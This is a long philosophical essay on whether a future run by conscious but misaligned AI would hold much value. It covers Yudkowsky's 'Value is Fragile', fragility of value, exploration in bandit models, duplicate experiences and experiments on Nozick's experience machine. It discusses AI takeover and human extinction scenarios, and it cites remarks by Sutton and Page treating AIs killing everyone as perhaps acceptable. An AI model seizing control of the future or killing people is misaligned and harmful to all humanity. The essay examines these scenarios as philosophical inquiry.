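# Why conscious machines would not be enough for a valuable future

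## The claim that consciousness is not enough

Much of the literature on the dangers of artificial intelligence concerns systems that outmatch people, take control of the future and use it for their own goals. Writers call such systems misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what people would want after learning more and thinking it over. Most people who hear of this possibility worry about being killed, but a few have answered that human extinction might not be such a loss in the long run. Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs killed everyone and humans turned out not to be "the final form of intelligent life". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss both remarks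 in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This answer appeals partly because the machines might be conscious. If they think and feel, the universe still has somebody in it, and preferring humans starts to look like prejudice. But according to the argument that consciousness is not enough, a future full of conscious machines could still contain little of value, because value depends on several things at once and consciousness is only one of them.

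Consciousness here means experience of any kind. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025), the philosopher Andrew Lee defines a conscious being as one that there is something it is like to be. Sentience here is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A mind that saw colors but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious but not sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, use "sentience" for subjective experience in general. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it, so a good meal has positive valence and a stomachache has negative valence.

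### Yudkowsky's essay

The argument's best-known source is Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. *Value is Fragile* claims that a future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with the "metamorals" people use to judge and revise them. The essay concludes a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky estimated that a full defense would draw on three-quarters of them.

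The essay opens with an imagined critic who finds this view parochial. The critic can easily picture a galactic civilization of agents quite unlike us who find great value in their own pursuits. Yudkowsky can picture it too, and would be delighted by it. He thinks that "if things go right", the future will hold beings who have pleasures no human could share and trade goods no human could imagine. He and the critic disagree about whether such a civilization would arise without anyone aiming for it. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI without the human inheritance would be far more likely to produce something like paperclips. The paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of a powerful agent with a narrow goal that people find worthless, always picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

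The critic's outlook is what Yudkowsky calls cosmopolitan, which means valuing other minds and ways of life, even very alien ones, for their own sake. He argues that this outlook is itself a human value, held by only some humans. A paperclip maximizer does not share it and has no reason to acquire it. If nobody with cosmopolitan values has any say over the future, nothing would work to make it varied and strange.

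Besides the easy case of paperclips, the essay considers minds that have almost all of human value but lack one piece. Without boredom, a mind might replay a single best experience forever. Without the wish that feelings be about something real, it might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. And a system that cared about everything except experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky holds that any one of these losses would remove nearly all the value from the future. He doesn't claim that every possible loss would do so. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. Losing all interest in novelty is a large change, even though it can be described in a few words, and the example doesn't show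 what would happen if a mind liked novelty somewhat less than people do.

Near the end Yudkowsky lists what a better civilization would have. It would consist of sentient beings with enjoyable experiences, not the same experience repeated, and tied to something beyond a sequence of pleasant inner feelings. They would learn, discover and choose freely. Sentient beings come first on the list, and the case of the unenjoyed discoveries explains why: a universe with "no one to bear witness to it" might as well not exist. So the essay makes consciousness necessary as well as insufficient. (Yudkowsky admits to not quite knowing whether a discoverer without experience is possible.)

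Some philosophers deny that consciousness is necessary for well-being. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have argued that AI agents built on language models could have well-being without being conscious. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that their arguments do not show this and lead to odder conclusions than the views they criticize. This dispute can stay open here, because all the futures under discussion include someone conscious and the question is what else those futures need to be valuable.

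### Complexity and fragility

This literature contains two theses that people often conflate. One, complexity of value, is the claim that what people care about cannot be reduced to one or a few simple principles. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, argues that an AI would need goals containing a great deal of information to do right without consulting humans further. Its main example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. Consciousness is second on the list, after life, and dozens more items follow, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

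Fragility of value is the claim that a slightly wrong specification of value could lose all of the value. If an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, then according to Arbital, an AI working from 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

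The phone number also shows that the two theses are independent, because it is fragile despite being short, while a long list can be sturdy. Suppose a future contains twenty goods, each present to a degree between 0 and 1. If the worth of the future is the average of the twenty, losing one good completely lowers that worth by at most 0.05. If it is the product, losing any one good reduces it to zero. Yudkowsky in effect claims, through his examples, that a few goods, such as novelty and contact with reality, behave like factors in a product. A long list of goods does not establish this, since the list is equally long in both cases.

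Arbital's general argument for the complexity of human values is that most 1,000-byte strings cannot be compressed, and that fewer than one in 1,024 will shrink even to 990 bytes. (The true share is more like one in 10²⁴.) But this applies to strings picked at random, and evolution and culture did not pick human values at random. The entry concedes that no central demonstration exists. It relies instead on the failure of past reductions, such as the attempt by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, to reduce everything to pleasure. Bentham's modern followers dispute that this attempt failed.

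### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky never sets the reasoning about conscious machines out in steps, but it needs roughly these:

1. That a mind is conscious does not settle what its experiences are like.
2. What they are like depends on the mind's goals and design.
3. The worth of those experiences depends on several features.
4. Minds not aimed at those features will rarely have them.

If all four hold, a future run by minds with other aims will probably contain little of value, even if they are all conscious.

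Few people will dispute the first step, since agony and delight are both conscious. The second is more empirical. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the behavior of curiosity from the feeling of it. A person who solves a small mystery at home both investigates and enjoys finding out. They argue that different machinery produces the investigating and the enjoyment, so an AI might have one without the other. They allow that today's AIs, which companies train to predict human writing, may acquire some of the human machinery, but they doubt it would last. An AI that redesigned itself for efficiency would probably find other ways to do the same work, and it would keep its feelings only if it cared about having them: "Being conscious and valuing consciousness are different properties." They acknowledge that this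 is a guess about engineering.

The third step is the central philosophical claim, and people who have thought hard about it disagree. Carlsmith reports having friends who would be quite happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with lives spent inside perfect illusions. They would be fine with the futures Yudkowsky regards as ruined. Four imagined futures bear mainly on this premise: the repeated perfect experience, the false feelings of discovery and love, the conscious minds with no sympathy for one another, and the contented makers of paperclips. The minds in each are conscious and may be enjoying themselves, and the question is whether anything important is missing.

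Suppose a valuable future does need something besides consciousness. That something might still arise as a by-product of work aimed at another goal, but the last premise says this would not happen often. Arbital's entry gives the most useful explanation of why. Giving people a little more freedom usually makes them a little happier, so an AI that wanted only happiness, and had only a little power, might well promote freedom. With a great deal of power, the same AI could instead fill the available space with brains set to maximum happiness, and it would no longer have a reason to promote freedom. In general, an agent that promotes one good only for the sake of another will stop when it finds a more efficient way to get the second. This reasoning assumes an agent capable of searching widely for such alternatives and single-minded enough to use them. A weaker or less driven AI might leave many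 by-products in place. Economies of conscious workers, slightly wrong definitions of happiness, the behavior of today's language models and alien civilizations all bear mainly on this premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it possible, though "quite unlikely", that conscious AIs would kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilization, caring for each other and taking satisfaction in what they made. They write that this future would be "less tragic" than a complete wasteland.

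### How little is little?

The phrase "less tragic than a wasteland" points to an ambiguity in the conclusion. A future with little worth might be worse than an empty universe, or about as good as one. It could also be good, even very good, and still have only a small fraction of the value of the best possible future.

Philosophers' idea of well-being, or how well a life goes for the one who lives it, implies that a future could be worse than nothing. A person in terrible and permanent agony has negative well-being, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, and such a life is worse for that person than no life at all. Yudkowsky's language mostly suggests a future no better than an empty one. He says that without the crucial dimension, the future "becomes null" and nobody would mourn its loss.

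*Better Futures*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, measures futures against the best feasible one. In one illustrative calculation, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it survives, its future is 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that mediocre future, a gain equal to 2% of the value of the best one. Leaving survival at 80% and making the future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. By this measure, a civilization can be pleasant to live in and still have only a tenth of the value it could have had. That tenth could also be far more good than human history has contained so far, so people may call it "little" or "enormous" without disagreeing about any facts.

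The thesis itself also has a weak and a strong version. Almost everyone grants the weak one, that consciousness by itself does not make a world good. Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, imagines Hell as a world whose inhabitants are conscious but know only pain, fear and failure all their lives. Lee uses the example to argue for the strong version, that consciousness in itself is neither good nor bad. A philosopher living in Hell might infer from the lives nearby that consciousness is bad in itself. That inference seems hasty to us, but so does inferring from our own good experiences that consciousness is good in itself.

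The strong version of the claim, which is contested, is that even contented minds may add little value. One obstacle is a view that Thomas Nagel expressed in *Mortal Questions* (1979) and that Lee opposes. Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". He can accept that Hell is bad, since enough suffering outweighs this positive value. But if Nagel is right, every conscious machine adds some good just by having experiences, and a very large number of dull but painless minds could together add a lot.

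A larger obstacle is that the strong thesis depends on the theory of welfare one starts from. Philosophers usually distinguish three. Hedonism holds that a life goes well through its balance of pleasure over pain. This makes the thesis hard to defend, because machines that enjoy themselves already have what matters. Desire theories hold that a life goes well when the one living it gets what they want. These are nearly as awkward for the thesis, since a mind that wants only paperclips and gets them has a good life, although a mind that wants real discoveries and gets only the feeling of them does not. Objective-list theories hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for us in their own right. The thesis is easy to defend on these theories, because contented machines without knowledge or friends are missing part of a good life.

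None of the three theories settles the matter alone. A hedonist can still say that the machines' pleasures are faint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's simple hedonism, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, yet many people say they would never take it. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others. An objective-list theorist has to explain why a list drawn from human lives should apply to a machine. Most philosophers think one account of well-being covers every being that can fare well or badly, but Christine Korsgaard has argued for different accounts for humans and other animals, and a defender of contented machines could argue for a separate account for machines. A hybrid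 theory holds that knowledge and friendship benefit someone only if that person enjoys or wants them. It is the closest of these theories to Yudkowsky's list, where experiences have to be both enjoyable and connected to something real.

All of these theories are about what makes a life good for the one living it. Only welfarists, who hold that well-being is the only thing of value, can treat that as the same question as whether a whole future is worth having. Someone who rejects welfarism could agree that a galaxy of contented machines is doing very well, by the machines' own standard and the hedonist's, and still think the galaxy lacks beauty or some other good that is not a benefit to anyone in particular.

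## A mind that repeats one perfect experience

In one future Yudkowsky imagines, a conscious mind wants nearly everything people want and lacks only the wish for something new. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, using every star it can reach. Nobody in this future suffers or is bored.

This story supports the argument that consciousness is not enough only if two claims are true. The first is that minds without a built-in taste for novelty are likely to end up repeating themselves. Mathematics can help with this one, because it concerns how efficient agents behave. The second is that the repetition would remove most of the future's value, and philosophers have argued over versions of that claim for a century.

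### What boredom covers

Yudkowsky begins a post about boredom, from the same series as *Value is Fragile*, by listing three human qualities so important that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He calls making such a list "a fool's errand" because human nature is immensely complicated. He also thinks we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these three qualities.

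Boredom applies to some kinds of repetition and not others. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, although it is the same motion for decades. But playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever ought to be boring, even if the pixels were a slightly different color each time.

Yudkowsky suggests that human boredom does not apply to two kinds of repetition. Some processes, such as breathing and cell division, are so simple that nobody could avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. Other activities, such as thinking and revising one's beliefs in light of evidence, are so general that their content keeps changing while their outline stays the same. Someone who tired of learning from evidence and chose to believe whatever people post on an internet forum would not be better off for the change. People want novelty in the wide range of activities between these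 extremes, where, as a first approximation, an activity is novel if they can still learn something from it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of looking too closely with a conscious chess program. Every game seems different to it, and it is content. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and it sees the same routine score the positions, sort the options and pick the top one, move after move. He calls this a "cute little nightmare" and does not predict it. It still raises a problem, because whether two activities count as the same depends on the level at which we describe them. Aliens with a narrower idea of sameness than ours might find a new shade of pixel novel enough, and their civilization would look to us like the same game repeated forever. Aliens with a broader idea might watch one day of one human life and take no interest in the rest of us.

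People also differ in how easily they get bored. Many will happily play the same racing game for years, perhaps because they notice small differences that an onlooker misses, or perhaps because they need less novelty than Yudkowsky does. The mind in the story of the endless replay is far outside this human range.

### Would any intelligent mind seek novelty?

One objection is that any mind clever enough to do science and build spacecraft should be prone to something like boredom, whatever its goals, because an agent that gets stuck doing one thing will miss better options.

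Yudkowsky agrees that every capable agent has to explore. He denies that it has to enjoy exploring or want to explore for its own sake. Our ancestors evolved boredom because trying new things helped them reproduce, but people now want novelty even when it has no further use, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. Novelty has become a terminal value for us, meaning we want it for its own sake, but another kind of agent might value it only instrumentally, as a means to something else.

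The standard model of how much such an agent would explore is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Suppose a machine has two arms, each paying either one dollar or nothing per pull. One arm pays out with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, but the player does not know which is which. The player can exploit by pulling the arm that has done better so far, or explore by pulling the other one in case the early results were misleading. A player who never explores might settle on the worse arm by bad luck, which would cost about $100,000 on average over a million pulls. But each pull of the worse arm earns ten cents less on average, so a good player does not want to explore much either.

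In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how little exploring is enough. Take any strategy that does well whatever the true payout rates are. Over a long run of T pulls, it must on average try the worse arm at least about ln(T)/D times, and the best strategies come close to this minimum. D measures how easily the results tell the two arms apart. If the worse arm pays with probability p and the better one with probability q, then

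D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. In a million pulls, an efficient player therefore tries the worse arm roughly 680 times, at a cost of $68. In a trillion pulls, the figure is about 1,350, only twice as many in a game a million times longer. The player in the longer game tries the worse arm about once in every 740 million pulls and repeats the better arm the rest of the time.

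Yudkowsky describes this in *Value is Fragile*, where he writes that most goal-driven agents would do "just so much efficient exploration" and then mostly repeat the best option they had found. If the arms are possible experiences and the payout is how exciting each one is, the agent endlessly replays the most exciting experience it has found.

In the real world, payout rates can change, and a player who has stopped checking the other arm will never learn that it has become the better one. An agent with rivals has another reason to keep exploring, because rivals can learn to predict and beat anyone who always does the same thing. There are also far more than two arms to try. The space of possible technologies and theorems is so large that even a mind with a very dull goal might spend ages on research, and might do more interesting mathematics along the way than people have done in all of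 history. This last point seems right, and it counts against the claim that such a future would contain no novelty.

But this kind of novelty lasts only while it is useful. Once a mind has beaten its rivals and learned to keep its surroundings stable, further research will rarely change what it does, so it will do less and less research. It would also explore only what is relevant to its goal. A gold-mining machine would drop a useless line of research but never get bored of digging. The explorers don't have to be conscious either. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while AIs without any experience search for a better one.

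So the usefulness of exploration does not guarantee a varied future, though it does keep some agents exploring for a long time. We also can't tell from the bandit model how many real AIs would have one fixed goal, a very long time horizon and a world stable enough for them to stop exploring.

### Whether the second replay adds anything

A hedonist can argue that nothing is wrong with endlessly replaying one perfect experience. Each replay feels as good as the first. If the mind forgets the earlier ones, it can't tell the difference, and if it remembers them and doesn't mind, nothing unpleasant has happened. Whatever made the first replay worth having is also present in the trillionth, so a trillion replays should be a trillion times as good as one. On this view, anyone who disagrees has to explain why later replays add less value.

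One possible explanation is that the later replays add no experience. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends a view that implies something close to this in *One Self* (1990). He asks the reader to imagine lying unconscious beside a duplicate while surgeons swap the two bodies' parts bit by bit. You don't seem to change places with your duplicate at any stage, yet by the end it seems that you must have. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings.

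In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. If Unification is true, the future of a mind that replays one perfect experience would contain exactly one excellent experience, however long that future lasted.

Bostrom rejects Unification partly because it implies that copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so a hedonist would have no objection to making the copy. If the universe is infinite, as the evidence he cites suggests, every possible human brain state would occur somewhere by chance. Under Unification, nobody could then cause or prevent any experience.

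Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin instead of 2.7. Normally we can trust our own reading because correct readings vastly outnumber mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count only once, the two kinds of reading would be equally common, and a reading would be no evidence of the true temperature. Bostrom adds that, under unification, your brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that another brain had already gone through. He thinks the surgery Zuboff describes involves two streams of experience throughout, however we describe the exchange of matter.

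These are good reasons to count a trillion replays as a trillion experiences, but they don't settle what the experiences are worth. On that question, some people's intuitions conflict with hedonism. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, supposes that all of humanity lives in a computer simulation, that 100 identical copies of it are running, and that the owners have nearly run out of money. The owners can either shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing everything. On average one copy survives either way, so anyone who adds up the value of each copy should be indifferent. Wei Dai prefers the sure thing and guesses that most people would. Wei Dai suggests that extra identical copies "don't add much utility", which would also explain why we see so little value in an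 AI that fills the universe with copies of one blissful mind, but presents this as an unsolved problem.

The intuition is harder to defend when the copies are in pain. If the hundredth copy of a happy mind adds almost nothing good, then the hundredth copy of a tortured mind should add almost nothing bad, which is close to the conclusion Bostrom found unacceptable. A defender could say that repetition makes good experiences less valuable but doesn't make bad ones less bad, because people want variety in their pleasures and don't care whether their torments are varied. This reply has some plausibility, but it needs its own argument.

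The total value of the replays also depends on how fast their value falls. If the first is worth 1 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, the total stays below 2. If they are instead worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no upper limit, but a trillion replays are still worth only about 28. A trillion different experiences worth 1 each would be worth a trillion. On either schedule, the replaying mind's future is better than nothing but has almost none of the value of a varied one, though the hedonist thinks the two are equally good.

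### Oysters, muzak and potatoes

Philosophers have mostly tested the idea of adding up experiences on a different case, a very long life in which each moment is barely good. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart described an "oyster-like" life with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. As Richard Kraut (2024) explains in his Tanner Lectures, McTaggart held that such a life, if long enough, would be better than any shorter human life, however wonderful.

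McTaggart took the same view of populations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he accepted that a universe with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than one with far fewer people with spectacular lives. He knew that some moralists would find this repugnant but saw no reason to think the repugnance "would be right". But he also believed that a certain amount of love is worth more than any amount of any other good, including pleasure. This fits his claim about the oyster only if no human life contains that much love, or if the oyster has some love too.

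The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a soul offered a choice between the rich life of the composer Joseph Haydn and an endless life as an oyster. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* defends choosing the oyster. It supposes that each day of Haydn's life is worth 100,000 units and each day of the oyster's is worth 0.1. It argues that 87 years at 95,000 units a day would be better than Haydn's 77 years at 100,000. A still longer life at a slightly lower level would be even better, and repeating this step enough times leads to the oyster. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which step is a mistake, even though each one looks like an improvement.

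In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Derek Parfit (1986) imagines choosing between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity, an endless life with nothing bad in it, where the only good things are "muzak and potatoes". Each day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living, but Parfit thinks that no number of such days could be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, attributes the dislike of muzak and potatoes to a failure of imagination. Readers who hear the phrase may picture something like a medieval peasant's life, although Parfit stipulated that nothing in these lives is bad.

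These cases bear less on the endless replay than they first seem to. Oyster lives and drab eternities contain a lot of poor experience, whereas the replayed experience is superb. Someone could choose the Century of Ecstasy over muzak and potatoes because ecstasy is so much better, and then, for the same reason, gladly choose an eternity of one repeated ecstasy. But the cases do suggest that many people don't judge a whole life by adding up its moments. That weakens the hedonist's defense of the replay, which relied on adding them up.

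Parfit also considers a long series of changes to the world, each of which takes a little from the best-off people and gives much more to others. Mozart's music disappears in the first change, Haydn's in the next, and after that Venice and then Verona. A perfectionist, in his sense, can say that a change makes things worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it greatly benefits people overall. Parfit also finds the drab world less repugnant if everyone in it gets one of the best experiences once in a lifetime. He is troubled partly because such things might disappear from the world altogether, and not just because each person has few of them. By this standard, a universe that plays one Mozart concerto for ever has lost all the other best things in life, however many times it repeats the concerto.

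Parfit was uneasy about perfectionism. He pointed out that the quality of music declines fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak, with no obvious place to draw a line, and said the view seemed to him "at times, crazy". Thirty years later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he was still trying to defend a strong form of lexical superiority, the idea that some goods outweigh any quantity of lesser ones.

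### Variety as a good in itself

The most direct argument against the replay is that variety is itself part of what makes a life good. Roderick Chisholm developed this idea from the work of the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano. In one of Chisholm's examples, described in Carlson (2016), looking at a painting is better than listening to a piece of music, but looking at the painting and then hearing the music may be better than looking at the painting and then at another exactly like it. If so, the value of the whole is not the sum of the values of its parts, because that sum would be higher for the two paintings.

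In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) describes the same idea applied to lives. Two lives have the same number of days, and every day in one is as good as every day in the other. In one life the days differ, while in the other the person does exactly the same thing each day. Chisholm and, later, Noah Lemos held that the varied life is better.

Heathwood also gives the standard reply, which draws on the work of Fred Feldman. Variety is usually very useful, since people who lack it get bored, and perhaps our intuition about the two lives just reflects that usefulness. The replaying mind is a good test of this reply, because it cannot get bored and so has no use for variety. If its future still seems poor to us, that is some evidence that variety matters in its own right. But a hedonist can answer that we haven't pictured such a mind. We imagine ourselves in its place, feel bored, and mistake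 our boredom for a flaw in its future. I don't think a thought experiment can rule this out, since the person judging it always brings a human sense of boredom to it.

Even if variety is good in itself, it might not matter enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusion. Chisholm's example shows at most that the painting and the music together are better than the two paintings, not how much better. A lack of variety would ruin the future only if variety multiplied the value of everything else rather than adding to it. The blog post's argument about the oyster can also be used against that stronger claim. If we start with a long and varied life and repeatedly make it slightly more repetitive and a good deal longer, each change looks acceptable, but we eventually reach the replay.

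A future that never repeats itself would not be enough either. Carlsmith points out that some non-repeating patterns won't do, such as the digits of pi or constantly changing static. A black-and-white screen of 100 by 100 pixels can show about 10³⁰¹⁰ different pictures, so a mind could watch random static until the last star burned out and almost certainly never see the same picture twice. If it delighted in each new picture, its life would be endlessly novel by its own standards.

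Yudkowsky's idea that a novel activity still has something to teach would exclude both random static and the digits of pi. Static contains no pattern to learn, and a short program can produce every digit of pi. But this requirement is much more specific than requiring something new. An AI told only never to repeat an experience could satisfy that instruction with static.

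## A mind that feels discovery and love but has neither

Another of the minds in *Value is Fragile* enjoys the feelings of making a discovery, meeting the perfect lover and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done any of these things.

Yudkowsky calls this future repetitive, because the mind's feeling of constantly meeting something new is as false as the rest. But the mind's experiences could be varied and still be false. It could feel that it had proved a different theorem every morning and fallen in love with a different person every spring. (The proofs would have to be faulty, since a valid proof found in a dream is still a discovery.) A lack of variety can't be what is wrong with this version of the future.

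Greater intelligence wouldn't make such a mind want real discoveries or a real lover. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking why a supermind would want the feeling of discovery without any discoveries, and why it wouldn't notice the mistake and rewrite its goals. The mind could know that its lover doesn't exist, but it would see this as a mistake only if it wanted a real lover. Real discoveries also take a lot of work, and a mind that wants only the feeling will skip the work once it can produce the feeling directly.

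### Nozick's argument

Yudkowsky says that this mind has become "its own experience machine", a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brains, so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. They would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two. While inside, they would think it was all really happening. Nozick expected readers to refuse, even though everyone else could plug in too, so they would not have to stay out to look after anyone.

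This argument against hedonism needs roughly four steps. The first two follow Weijers and Nicholls (2018), and the third comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

1. Even when they ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people would choose reality over the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
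3. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality really is good for a person.
4. So there is more to how well a life goes than how it feels from the inside.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation of why people refuse would defeat it. Its third step can't be a strict deduction. In the encyclopedia's example, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't care about wealth is wrong.

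Hawkins (2015), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, notes that the argument, if it works, counts against not just hedonism but every theory on which only mental states make a life go well. If so, a future of profound and varied experiences would fall short for the same reason as a future of simple pleasure.

Nozick gave three reasons to refuse to plug into the experience machine. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. We also want contact with something deeper than a world people have made. Nozick then imagined more machines to supply what the first lacked. A transformation machine would make you brave and kind before you plugged in, and a result machine would bring about whatever you would have achieved in the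 world. He thought these would still leave something out, and that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves rather than have machines live them for us.

In 1989 Nozick added a case without a machine. A man takes pride in his art, but his friends and the critics only pretend to admire it. His partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our children, however happy it felt. The man enjoys feeling loved because he thinks he is loved, and Nozick argued that he wants this belief to be true.

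### The discovery pill

In an earlier essay, *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky discusses a simpler device, a pill that simulates the joy of scientific discovery. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that such pills would soon replace real discovery, which would be too dull to compete. Yudkowsky agreed that the pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them.

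Yudkowsky accepts that happiness is one of the things we act for. But to show that it is the only thing of value, a hedonist has to show that no other consequence of our actions matters in its own right, not just that happiness is usually among the consequences or even the most important one. A screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room, where nobody ever sees them, also has no value for Yudkowsky. He thinks a scientific discovery is valuable only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. The discovery and the joy also have to be connected. If a mind's unconscious machinery did real science while the mind dreamed about other discoveries, it would have both and still lack what Yudkowsky wants.

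This essay says that "full value" requires both the feeling of discovery or love and the real thing, so the feeling alone might still have some value. *Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim that a future without the real thing would have almost no value.

Nozick asks what is good for the person in the tank, while Yudkowsky asks what kind of future we should aim for. Yudkowsky would be disturbed if people retreated into simulated worlds and fell in love with characters that had no minds, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, so in his view a hidden manipulator could make a future worse without changing how anyone felt. Someone could think the people in these simulations were doing very well and still agree with him that we shouldn't aim for such a future.

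### Habit and attachment

One hedonist reply is that we have a sound habit of valuing the truth because knowing it usually makes our lives more pleasant. Someone who wrongly believes that their business is thriving or their marriage is happy will often find out, and it will hurt. A person who cared only about pleasure would therefore benefit from developing a strong dislike of being deceived, and couldn't turn it off for a thought experiment in which the deception is harmless. Silverstein defended a related view in 2000. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to conflict with hedonism.

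Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains why promising that the machine will never break down might not help. Intuition works by quickly and unconsciously comparing a new case with past experience. Nobody has experienced a machine that never breaks down, so our reaction may depend on memories of machines that broke down.

But people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it because it was useful, as happened with novelty. If the desire for truth developed the same way, people do want contact with reality for its own sake, and the second step of Nozick's argument holds. The third step is more doubtful, because people would have this desire whether or not contact with reality was good for them.

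Another reply is that people refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they already have. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers cites an experiment in which students who filled out a survey were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10% swapped when offered the chance for free, although roughly half should have wanted to if the choice had depended only on their tastes. Plugging into the machine means giving up far more than the students were asked to. If attachment explains the refusal, people who learned that they were already in a machine should be reluctant to leave it.

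### What people choose

Felipe De Brigard tested this prediction in 2010. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a simulation that someone plugged you into by mistake, and asks whether you want to leave. De Brigard put this to undergraduates who hadn't studied philosophy. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine. That rose to 87% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and was 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

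These results fit badly with the idea that nearly everyone puts reality first. But each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 46% and 50% is one person. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine also means losing your friends and your home, and that wanting to keep them isn't a bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends a psychological explanation, arguing that status quo bias and risk aversion may both influence the choice.

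In a larger study, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original version, 66 chose reality and 13 (16%) chose the machine. About a third of those who chose reality ignored the rules of the thought experiment when giving their reasons, for example by citing a fear that the machine would malfunction.

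Another version was about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life, and the students had to say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on everyone else. About 55% of roughly 80 students chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 16 points of that increase to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to balancing the status quo.

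Weijers concluded that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could think that reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure is better still. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

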